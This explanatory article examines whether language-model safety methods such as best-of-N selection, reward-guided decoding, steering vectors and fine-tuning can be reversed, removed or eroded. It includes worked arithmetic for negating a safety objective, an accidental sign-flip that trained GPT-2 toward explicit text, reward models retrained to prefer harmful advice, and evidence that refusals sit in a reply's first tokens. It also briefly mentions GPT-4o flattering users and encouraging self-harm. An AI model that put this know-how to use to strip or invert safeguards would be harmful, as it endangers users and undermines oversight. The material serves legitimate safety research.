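# Can safety methods for language models be reversed by small changes? Extra computation, steering and tools at answer time

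## Making answers safer without retraining the model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models to refuse requests for dangerous help, but repeating that training is slow and expensive. So they also use safety methods that work while the finished model is answering. They let it reason for longer, choose among several drafts, shift the numbers inside it in a chosen direction, or connect it to outside tools such as web search. The main appeal is that none of this requires retraining, but whoever controls a method can also change its aim without retraining. Researchers therefore study how small a change can make such a method harmful, or undo protection that a model already had.

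Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "Your parcel will arrive on", a model might give "Monday" a probability of 0.4 and "Tuesday" 0.3. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

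P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

The model picks each token partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers on different runs. Each token also affects the odds of every later token, so a small change near the start can lead to a very different answer.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, a developer trains the model on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, including abuse. Later safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer others helpfully. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more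 likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls this feedback "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour" because raters make mistakes and have biases.

Safety training mostly leaves the model's knowledge in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers find it hard to remove knowledge from a model once it has been trained in. Safety training instead makes the words of a refusal more likely than the words of an answer after a harmful request, and anything that shifts those odds back weakens the protection.

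### Where a developer can intervene

*Safety Context Injection* (2026) divides safety methods into those that change the weights and those that act at inference, when the trained model is run. In *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) give reasons for preferring methods that act at inference. Retraining takes money and labelled data, can overwrite useful knowledge, and is impossible for outsiders if the owner keeps the model's weights private. Methods applied at inference also let a developer switch objectives immediately.

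Best-of-N selection is the easiest of these methods to picture. The model writes N answers to the same question, a program called a scorer rates how harmful or how good each one is, and the user sees only the answer with the best rating. A common scorer for toxic language is Perspective, from Jigsaw and a team at Google, which returns a number between 0 and 1. Researchers usually treat 0.5 as the dividing line, and Saglam and Kalogerias cite earlier work in which classifications based on that line matched human ratings 88% of the time. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* that the method succeeds only if at least one of the answers is good and the selection step finds it.

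A developer can also apply a scorer while the model is still generating the answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) covers several methods that use a score to influence the choice of individual tokens without changing the model's weights.

With longer reasoning, the model instead writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and may revise them. If asked whether two household cleaners are safe to use together, it can list what each contains and consider how the ingredients react before replying. Some developers instruct the model to do this, while others train it beforehand to decide how long to reason. Both longer reasoning and best-of-N selection are forms of test-time scaling, which means using more computation on each answer without changing the trained model.

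Steering changes the model's internal activity. At each stage of processing, a model represents text as a long list of numbers. Researchers can compare the lists for toxic and harmless writing and work out a direction that leads from one to the other. A steering vector is a list of numbers that points in such a direction, and the developer adds it to the model's activity while the model writes. SafeInfer, a method that appears in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), adds a "safety amplification vector" and then guides the choice of tokens towards safe text.

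Finally, a developer can let the model call outside programs, such as a web search or a code runner, while it answers. This is called tool augmentation. A chatbot that can search the web can check whether a manufacturer has recalled a car seat, while a model on its own would rely on training text that may be a year old. Pan and colleagues mention a system that retrieves material to keep its answers in line with human values as those values change. Unlike the other methods, retrieval has the drawback that strangers wrote most of what the model finds, even though the developer decides whether it can search.

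### Reversal, removal and erosion

A technology is dual-use if the same capability can serve good and bad ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of programs that find software flaws, which defenders use to repair the flaws and attackers use to break in. Neither has to modify the program. Many worries about safety methods are more specific because they do involve a modification, and it helps to distinguish three kinds.

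Suppose a furniture shop runs a customer-service chatbot on an open-weight model, one whose trained weights anyone can download and alter. The model writes four replies to each customer message, a scorer rates them for abusiveness, and the software sends the least abusive one.

An employee with a grudge edits the software so that it sends the most abusive of the four drafts. The model, the scorer and the drafts are the same as before. This is **reversal**, which means using a safety method to produce the harm it was built to prevent. The scores that let the software avoid abusive drafts also let it pick them out, though it can only send what the model has written.

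A debt collector downloads the same model, and it declines to write threatening letters. The collector then deliberately takes away its tendency to refuse, which is called **removal**.

The shop wants the chatbot to sound more like its staff, so it trains the model further on ten thousand polite transcripts. These contain nothing harmful, but in nearly all of them the agent agrees to what the caller wants. Afterwards the chatbot gives a caller another customer's home address, which it would previously have refused to do. This is **erosion**, an unintended loss of safety caused by a change made for another purpose.

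The distinction affects how the problem can be caught. Scanning training data for harmful material might stop the debt collector, but would find nothing wrong with the shop's transcripts. Reversal leaves the weights alone, so testing the model by itself would not reveal the fault, and someone would have to test the whole chatbot. Removal makes a model available to people who want something harmful from it, while reversal harms ordinary users, such as customers who ask about a sofa and are insulted.

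### What "small" can mean

Many safety methods work by lowering some number, and changing one sign makes them raise it instead. Saglam and Kalogerias, whose method makes a model's output less toxic, acknowledge that someone could run it in reverse. They doubt this would help malicious users much, because they designed the method for base models, which only continue a text.

Size can also refer to how much of the model changes. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples, and it doesn't have to change every weight. Google Cloud offers a "parameter-efficient" version that updates a relatively small subset of the weights, which are also called parameters. Steering changes no weights. In Llama 3.1-8B, a model from Meta with about eight billion weights, each internal list has 4,096 numbers, so a steering vector for one stage of the model also has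 4,096 numbers, or about one for every two million weights in the model.

According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, fine-tuning an open-weight model to behave in ways its developer never intended "requires little expertise or cost". Thousands of versions with the guardrails already removed are available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and downloading one takes less skill than making one.

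A change is often small on one of these scales and large on another. Changing a sign is a trivial edit, but only someone who controls the scoring step can make it. Selecting among eight drafts takes about eight times as much computation as writing one. Full fine-tuning may alter every weight in a model and still be cheap, and a very large open-weight model is free to download but expensive to run. The claim that "a small change broke the safeguard" is therefore incomplete unless its author names the scale. Effort is probably the most important scale for people defending a model. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

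### Who is in a position to make the change

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access to a model, from none to a full release of weights, data and code. People with different levels of access face very different limits.

The first user works with a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers. This user can rephrase or resend a request and, with programming access, can also collect many drafts and connect the model to other software. The user cannot access the model's weights or internal activity, and the provider can filter inputs and outputs.

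The second is a customer whom the provider allows to fine-tune. The customer uploads examples and the provider does the training, so the customer never handles the weights. In a January 2024 policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) called such services "fundamentally at odds" with the original models' guardrails. Providers have some control. Microsoft documents a check that scans a customer's data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm before training, and fails the job if it finds too much. Google keeps the tuned model on its own cloud, and the customer reaches it through an endpoint (in effect a network address), according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

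This middle level is shrinking at OpenAI. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

The third person has downloaded open weights and can do everything described so far. Casper and colleagues call external filters "trivial" for such a person to disable. The developer also can't take the model back. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The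 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists other full releases, including GLM-4.6 and the Qwen3 family, and finds no tamper-resistant safeguards in either.

| Can this person… | User of a hosted model | Customer who may fine-tune | Holder of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| choose among several drafts? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| connect tools? | Where the provider allows it | Where the provider allows it | Yes |
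| change the weights? | No | Indirectly, through training examples | Yes |
| add a steering vector? | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |
| switch off outside filters? | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |
| keep the model if the developer withdraws it? | No | No | Yes |

### Counting wrong answers in both directions

To find out whether a change has made a model less safe, researchers send it a set of harmful requests and count how many it fulfils. The share it fulfils is the harmful compliance rate, which papers often call the attack success rate. A model that fulfils 30 of 200 requests has a rate of 15%. This rate does not measure harm outside the test.

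A model that refuses every request has a harmful compliance rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers also need to test harmless requests that may look suspicious, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Refusing these is called over-refusal, which Anthropic defines as "refusing to respond to benign prompts". Suppose a developer adds a steering vector and the harmful compliance rate falls from 15% to 5%, while refusals of harmless requests rise from 2% to 30%. The model has mostly become more reluctant to answer, and it may be no better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

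Making a model respond more safely to harmful requests does not always make it refuse more benign ones. Anthropic reported that, in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported both a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

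The second measure can also mislead on its own. After the furniture shop fine-tuned its chatbot, the chatbot probably turned away fewer legitimate customers. A manager who looked only at complaints about unhelpful answers would conclude that it had improved.

Two studies can also report different rates for the same model because they count differently. Saglam and Kalogerias generate three continuations of each prompt and count the prompt as toxic if any of them scores above 0.5. If each continuation independently had a 5% chance of scoring above 0.5, that rule would give a rate of about 14%.

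## Why a method that avoids harm can be pointed the other way

To make the furniture shop's chatbot send its rudest draft, the employee only had to change which end of an existing scale the software chose from. Many safety methods seem open to the same change, and the reasoning behind that worry is short:

1. A method that steers a model away from harmful text needs a signal that separates harmful text from harmless text.
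2. A signal that ranks texts from safest to most harmful also ranks them from most harmful to safest.
3. The procedure that searches for texts at one end of the ranking works equally well at the other end.
4. Therefore, anyone who can negate the method's aim has a working search for harm.

It is hard to dispute that a ranking of answers from safest to most harmful can be reversed. Some scorers predict the probability that a finished answer will be safe, and a 97% chance of a safe answer is also a 3% chance of a harmful one. Some methods avoid harm without a signal that separates harmful answers from safe ones, such as refusing every request. Longer reasoning is a partial exception, since it involves no score to negate. The argument applies most directly to methods with a scorer and to steering vectors, which a developer can subtract instead of add.

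The remaining uncertainty is the search, which might work worse in reverse or turn up nothing that a malicious person could use. Urbina and colleagues give a well-known example from outside language in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). They changed a program that normally penalised toxicity to reward it instead, and the program proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic.

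### One formula for both directions

Many methods use the same rule to turn scores into behaviour. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, write it for single tokens, and it works for whole drafts too:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(λ × safety score)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so after multiplying, the software rescales the results to add up to 1. exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. When the Greek letter λ (lambda) is zero, the probabilities stay the same, and a larger λ shifts more of the probability to text with high safety scores.

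Suppose a model has three possible drafts of a reply:

| Draft | Safety score | Old probability | At λ = 2 | At λ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | +1 | 90% | 98.8% | 34.8% |
| Doubtful | 0 | 8% | 1.2% | 22.9% |
| Harmful | −1 | 2% | 0.04% | 42.3% |

At λ = 2, the software multiplies the harmless draft's 0.90 by e², about 7.39, and gets 6.65. The doubtful draft stays at 0.08 because e⁰ is 1. The harmful draft's 0.02 is multiplied by e⁻² and shrinks to 0.0027, about 0.04% of the 6.73 total. At λ = −2, the harmless and harmful drafts swap multipliers. The harmless draft shrinks to 0.122 and the harmful one grows to 0.148, which is 42% of the new total.

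At λ = −2, the harmful draft is the most likely of the three, but the model still writes one of the others more than half the time. The original odds were 45 to 1 in favour of the harmless draft over the harmful one. Setting λ to 2 multiplies those odds by about 55, and setting it to −2 divides them by about 55. The effect is equally strong in both directions, but a push towards harm first has to overcome the original odds. At λ = −4, the probability of the harmful draft rises to 92%.

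Einbinder and colleagues explain that the rule uses an exponential because that form gives the highest average score for a given departure from the model's usual probabilities. The usual measure of that departure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move away from the usual ones. When λ is negative, the same algebra gives the lowest average score for a given departure, so the reversed method is as efficient at finding harm, by the scorer's own standard, as the original was at avoiding it.

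Einbinder and colleagues prefer a cut-off to the exponential rule, which alters the odds of every token, even in answers that would have been safe anyway. Their method discards any token whose predicted safety falls below a threshold and keeps the rest in their original proportions. In the toy example, a threshold that removes only the harmful draft leaves the harmless one with a 92% chance and the doubtful one with 8%. A cut-off can also be reversed, since software that kept only the drafts below the threshold would send the harmful one every time.

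### An early test in both directions

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) applies the exponential rule to one token at a time. At each step, it takes the language model's most likely tokens, uses a much smaller model to score how well each would fit the desired style, and reweights them. When the language model is large, the scoring adds only about 3% to the computation needed to generate text.

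Most of their experiments reduced toxicity, but one used a scorer trained on product and film reviews to make text either more positive or more negative. Without steering, GPT-2 Large, a small OpenAI model from 2019, continued neutral openings in a positive tone 50% of the time. Weak steering raised this to 86% when aimed at positive text and lowered it to 17% when aimed at negative text. At the greatest strength the figures were 97% and about 4%, so the search worked almost equally well in both directions.

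Neutral openings are an easy case because the model was equally likely to continue them in either tone. Deng and Raffel also used openings that GPT-2 Large almost always continued in one tone, which is closer to the situation of a safety-trained model that nearly always refuses. The model's strong tendency reduced the effect of steering but didn't prevent it. At the strongest setting, 64% of continuations were positive after negative openings, and 71% were negative after positive ones.

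The text also became less fluent. Researchers measure fluency by perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. Perplexity rose from 11.4 to about 13 with a gentle push and to about 40 with the strongest. The figures were nearly the same for both directions.

### A detoxification method and its reverse

The method that Saglam and Kalogerias published in February 2026 makes text less toxic by adjusting the prompt's embeddings, without changing the model's weights or how it chooses tokens. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model first converts each token into. In GPT-2 Large, each list has 1,280 numbers.

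First, the model writes a continuation and Perspective scores its toxicity. The software then makes several copies of the embeddings, changes each copy slightly at random, and has the model write a continuation from each one. Perspective scores these too. Suppose the original continuation scores 0.80, and the continuations from two of the copies score 0.84 and 0.71. The first change made the text slightly more toxic, and the second made it considerably less toxic.

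The software weights each random change by the difference it made to the score, and averages the results. This gives a rough estimate of the direction in which toxicity rises fastest, and the software moves the embeddings the opposite way:

new embeddings = old embeddings − step size × estimated direction

If the new embeddings have turned too far from the originals, the software pulls them back to a set limit. The cycle repeats until a continuation scores below 0.5. In the main experiments, this took at most about three cycles on average. The procedure only tries inputs and compares scores, so it doesn't require information about how the model or the scorer works internally. It would run the same way whatever the score measured.

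The hardest test used 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. GPT-2 Large wrote at least one toxic continuation out of three for 63.9% of them, compared with 0.3% when the method was running. The low rate is partly due to the test's design, because the method stops once a continuation scores below 0.5 and the test uses the same scorer to count scores above 0.5. The average of each prompt's worst score is a fairer measure, and it fell from 0.591 to 0.156. Reward-augmented decoding reached 0.209 at almost the same fluency.

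Saglam and Kalogerias also rescored the texts with Detoxify, a different toxicity scorer. The gap between the two methods nearly disappeared for GPT-2 Large (0.114 against 0.121) but was wide for Qwen3-4B (0.091 against 0.237). The newer method is also slower, averaging nine seconds per prompt on Llama 3.1-8B, compared with one second for reward-augmented decoding.

When they converted the adjusted embeddings back into words, they recovered the original prompt every time. Someone reading the prompt to detect misuse would therefore see nothing unusual, and presumably the same would be true if the method were reversed.

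Only the minus sign and the stopping rule make this procedure a safety method. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge in their impact statement that someone could misuse the method by reversing the direction, but they expect no "meaningful malicious utility" from this because they built the method for base models.

The paper's own figures support this. GPT-2 Large, on its own, wrote something toxic for nearly two-thirds of the prompts. With more random sampling and 25 continuations of each prompt instead of three, the share rose to 99.1%. Someone who wants toxic text from a base model can therefore get it by running the model more times.

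But this reason depends on the kind of model, and in April Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) extended the method to chat models with safety training in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*. They replaced Perspective with OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text in 13 categories of harm, such as violence and illicit activity, and they minimised whichever score was highest. They tested five models, with 1 billion to 20 billion weights, on 400 direct harmful requests and 2,000 disguised ones. The method removed nearly every reply that the tool flagged, typically within two cycles.

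The February reason therefore no longer covers everything the method can do. But the method might not work in reverse on a safety-trained model, because such models tend either to refuse or to comply, with little in between. A search that starts from a harmful reply only has to reach a nearby refusal, but when the starting point is a firm refusal, every small random change may lead to another refusal. The scores are then nearly equal, so the differences between them don't show which way to move.

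The method is also less dangerous because it requires access to the model's embeddings. People with open weights have that access, but they would find it easier to download an unrestricted model.

Other researchers say less about reversal. In their ethics statement, Deng and Raffel present their method as a way to control text and reduce toxicity, and do not mention misuse. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) train a scorer to predict from a half-written answer how good the finished answer will be, and use the predictions to guide the rest. They accept that someone could use such guidance to generate harmful content. But they argue that some protection remains, because the method only chooses among things the underlying model would plausibly write, and a developer can give that model safety training first.

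This protection is partial. Liu and colleagues tested a safety-trained Llama 3 model on prompts designed to get round safety training, and about 7% of its replies were unsafe before they added any guidance. A reversed search could favour those replies, since the model already produces them some of the time. The figure was 35% for a version of the model without its restrictions, and a malicious person could start from that version instead.

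In the same experiment, Liu and colleagues trained one scorer on the safe model's replies and another on the unrestricted model's replies. Guidance from the first raised the safe model's share of safe replies to 96.1%, and guidance from the second raised it to 97.5%. They suspect the second scorer did better because the unrestricted model's replies were more varied. The difference is about three of the 200 test prompts, so it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the scorer trained on the most harmful replies may be the best at steering a model away from harm, which would also make it better at steering a model toward harm when reversed.

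### A sign error in 2019

One vivid case of reversal happened by accident. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a cheerful tone. People chose the "most positive and happy" of four continuations, and a scorer learned to predict their choices. Their instructions were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2's weights so that its text scored highly.

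A model that chases a score without restraint soon writes nonsense. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's writing moved away from that of the original:

reward = score − β × departure from the original model

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues show that the best possible model under this rule has the exponential form given above, with 1/β in place of λ. Unlike reward-augmented decoding, their method changes the model's weights, but both methods aim for a distribution of this form.

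During a routine reorganisation of the code, a bug flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. They do not spell out the arithmetic, but presumably the first flip negated the whole reward, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty, leaving only the score negated. The model kept writing natural English while training pushed it towards the lowest possible scores. It quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

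Ziegler and colleagues call the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same account. Both accounts propose a mechanism like the cord that workers in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the production line. The people rating the text could see what was happening, and such a mechanism would have let any of them halt the training.

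This is one anecdote about a very small model, and the researchers give no measurements from the faulty run. Still, it is good evidence that reversal takes no skill, because nobody had collected harmful examples or decided what the harmful text should contain. The raters' instructions had already put explicit text at the bottom of the scale, and the faulty program pushed the model toward it. The penalty meant to keep the model's text readable also kept the explicit text readable.

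### Scorers that learn to prefer harm

Even when every sign in the code is correct, a method can be reversed if its scorer gives harmful answers higher scores. Developers routinely download other people's scorers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) investigates how much further training it takes to reverse a scorer's ratings. The experiments started with two leading open scorers, one built on Llama 3.1-8B and one on Qwen3-8B, whose makers had trained them on 26 million comparisons between answers.

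Puri and Prakash trained each scorer on 1,000 more comparisons from a single field, either medicine or finance. Every comparison paired sound advice with plausible but harmful advice of similar length and caution, with the harmful advice labelled as better. They then tested the scorers on 799 new pairs from eight fields, including law, sport and home safety. One AI model wrote the training pairs and another wrote the test pairs, so a scorer could not succeed just by recognising a familiar style.

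Before the extra training, the Llama-based scorer preferred the harmful advice in none of the pairs. After the medical training it preferred it in 87.6% of pairs, and after the financial training in 97.6% (another table in the paper gives 95.5%). The change also spread to the seven fields outside each extra training set, where the rates were 86.0% after the medical training and 97.3% after the financial training.

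Extra training of any kind can disturb a model, so as a control, Puri and Prakash trained another copy on 1,000 medical comparisons in which both answers were sound and the politer one counted as better. This copy preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs. That much erosion would worry a developer, but it is far from a reversal.

A standard check might not catch the reversed scorers. On RewardBench 2, a general test of scorers, the original Llama-based scorer got 83.8%, the reversed versions got 79.0% and 78.5%, and the unmodified Qwen-based scorer got 77.9%. A developer choosing by overall score would therefore pick either reversed scorer, which prefers harmful advice, instead of the Qwen-based one, which does not. Scores on the safety part of the test fell further, from 96.3% to 89.8% after the financial training and to 85.3% after the medical training, but neither of these lower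 scores looks alarming by itself.

The reversal was also incomplete. On broad questions, such as what the answerer would do with one wish, the medically trained scorer scored the harmful answer higher in 17% of pairs and the financially trained one did so in 37%. The original scorer had scored sound advice about 37 points higher than harmful advice on average, while the reversed scorers scored harmful advice only about 3 points higher. Negating the original scores in the software would keep the full 37-point gap, but in favor of harmful advice. A larger gap means a stronger push under the exponential rule, but makes no difference if the software simply sends the top-scoring draft.

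Puri and Prakash traced this to two separate changes inside the scorer. The scorer represents each answer as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and the score is higher when the arrow points closer to a fixed direction. In the original scorer, the arrows for sound and harmful answers to the same question were about 28° apart. Harmful training brought them within 3.5° of each other, and politeness training brought them within 4°. Only the harmful training also turned the arrows for harmful answers closer to the fixed direction than those for sound answers. Narrow training therefore seems to bring the scores closer together whatever its content, while the content determines which answers score higher.

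The same comparisons had less effect on the chat models that the scorers came from. The Llama chat model favoured the harmful answer in 24.8% of pairs before training and in 54% to 71% afterwards, depending on the training method. Chat models and scorers can only be compared roughly here, because chat models don't produce scores and Puri and Prakash used the probability of each answer instead. The result still suggests that developers should guard their scorers at least as carefully as their models. A reversed scorer doesn't generate text, so it would lead to harm only if the model it guides could produce the harmful answer.

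### What a reversed search finds

Searching for replies with low safety scores may not find what a malicious person wants, because the results depend on what the scorer measures. In their April paper, Saglam and Kalogerias point out that a reply can be polite and free of swearing and still give detailed instructions for illegal activity. A scorer that looks only for offensive language would rate that reply as harmless, so searching for its lowest scores would lead to insults rather than the instructions.

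A broader scorer such as OpenAI's moderation tool comes closer to what a criminal might want, since it has a category for illicit activity. But it rates what a text is about without checking whether the instructions would work, so a reversed search would not favor a correct recipe over a convincing but wrong one.

So reversal mainly threatens a chatbot's own users, as it did in the furniture shop. A chatbot needs no expertise to insult them or give them bad advice. Puri and Prakash taught their scorers to prefer such advice, in the form of plausible medical or financial answers that would hurt whoever followed them.

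Pushing harder brings text closer to the end of the scale but also makes it less fluent. With LLaMA 65B, a far larger model than GPT-2, Deng and Raffel's strongest setting cut the average worst toxicity from 0.337 to 0.133 but raised perplexity from 10.4 to 28.6. Saglam and Kalogerias removed every toxic continuation from GPT-2 Large under the more random sampling, but perplexity rose from 7.7 to 14.0. These experiments pushed towards safety, but pushing the other way would probably reduce fluency by a similar amount, as it did when Deng and Raffel changed the tone of text. Einbinder and colleagues add that the exponential can magnify a scorer's errors, so a strong push may favour text that the scorer has misjudged. Abusive text can still be abusive when it is less fluent, but a single wrong step can make long technical instructions useless.

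The underlying model must also be able to write the harmful text. The formula multiplies probabilities, and no multiplier can raise a probability of zero. Very small probabilities are a serious obstacle too. If the harmful draft in the toy example had a chance of one in a million instead of one in fifty, setting λ to −2 would raise it only to about one in 28,000. With best-of-N selection, a person would need around a million drafts to expect a single harmful one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find excellent answers outside what the model typically writes, and the same limitation would apply to a search for terrible ones.

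How much protection this gives depends on why the harmful text is improbable. If a model never learned how to do something, reweighting its drafts will not supply the knowledge. If it did learn, and safety training only made a refusal more likely, the harmful answer keeps some probability, and a search can raise that probability. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou et al., 2024) showed that people can use the safety training of open-weight models for harmful ends without training the models further.

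## How small changes to a model's weights weaken its refusals

A change to the weights can weaken a model's tendency to refuse, which a reversed search has to work around for every request. A small change can be enough, and the person making it may not be thinking about safety.

### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give the best-known explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. When they gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

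They then took the base version of the same model, which has had no safety training, and began its replies with a refusal. The base model complied with 68.6% of the harmful requests without this opening, and with 2.1% when its reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Google's Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model's training data contains many refusals, so the model can finish one that has been started for it. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by teaching the model to begin its replies to harmful requests with a refusal.

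The product rule for the probability of a text makes the weakness easier to see:

P(harmful reply) = P(its first words) × P(the rest, given those first words)

Suppose training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The harmful reply becomes 500 times rarer, so the model will look much safer on ordinary tests. But if anything gets it past those first words, it will still finish the harmful reply nine times out of ten.

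To find out whether real models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that safety-trained models and their base versions gave to each token in harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and were similar after that. They attribute this to how developers collect training data. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so raters never mark that part down.

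Fine-tuning also has its largest effect on those opening tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most, and the model's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights.

### What later work revised

Qi and colleagues showed that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response, and later papers tried to explain why. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, point out that training has the strongest effect on words to which the model gives a low probability. If a base model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.02 after "I", training on a refusal has a lot to change. Once the text reads "I cannot fulfil your", the model may already give "request" a probability of 0.95, leaving almost nothing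 to learn. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for models that become nearly certain of each later word. Real models are less certain. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off at roughly 0.5, which they describe as a soft form of their assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, that early tokens receive more of the training signal because they influence every later prediction.

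Lyu and colleagues also think that calling refusals "shallow" only partly explains their weakness. They found that a model can start giving a harmful answer well after it has begun to refuse, because it tends to continue from the text just before. In their view, extending refusals a few words deeper into a reply would help less than training the model to return to refusing from any point in the reply.

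Shallowness depends on the training method. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the model continued it in 42% of cases before this training and 3% afterwards. Its general helpfulness barely fell. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training programme suppressed unsafe words 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the request and commit to a decision before it replies, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, depending on which way it was changed.

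Other results suggest that a model can still detect harm after it stops refusing, and that the link between detection and refusal is what breaks easily. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity separates harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply gets longer. The signal is strong at the special markers that open the assistant's turn and weak in the words the model is writing. In models that process sound, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning suppressed refusal but left detection intact.

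### Erosion by harmless fine-tuning

Real models have the same problem as the furniture shop's chatbot. In 2023, a team led by Qi reported that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes made models less safe. The 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues measures this effect for three everyday tasks. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 1.5% of harmful requests and Gemma with 1.8%.

| Harmful compliance after fine-tuning on… | Llama, ordinary | Llama, protected | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, protected |
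|---|---|---|---|---|
| summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| school mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends heavily on the model and the task. Fine-tuning on summarising conversations made the Llama model about fifteen times as likely to comply with a harmful request but had almost no effect on Gemma. A developer who tested only Gemma would have concluded that fine-tuning on a harmless task is safe.

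The "protected" columns come from a modified form of fine-tuning that resists changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens and lets later ones change freely. Models trained this way did nearly as well on the tasks themselves as those given ordinary fine-tuning, although the Llama model scored 37.4% in mathematics instead of 41.7%. When the training examples were harmful, the modified method kept the Llama model's compliance rate at 4.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 88.9%. This is good evidence for the "first few words" account, since protecting only those words preserved most of the safety. The method works as a safeguard only where the model's owner runs the training, as in a hosted fine-tuning service, because someone with a downloaded copy can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

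*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which training on as few as 100 harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety.

### An audit of public models

Most of these experiments use models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) instead tested fine-tuned models that other people had published on Hugging Face. The main study covers two groups of small models: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and eight related models, and Qwen3-1.7B and four fine-tuned versions of it. The published models have varied uses, including writing code, calling software functions and screening other models' output.

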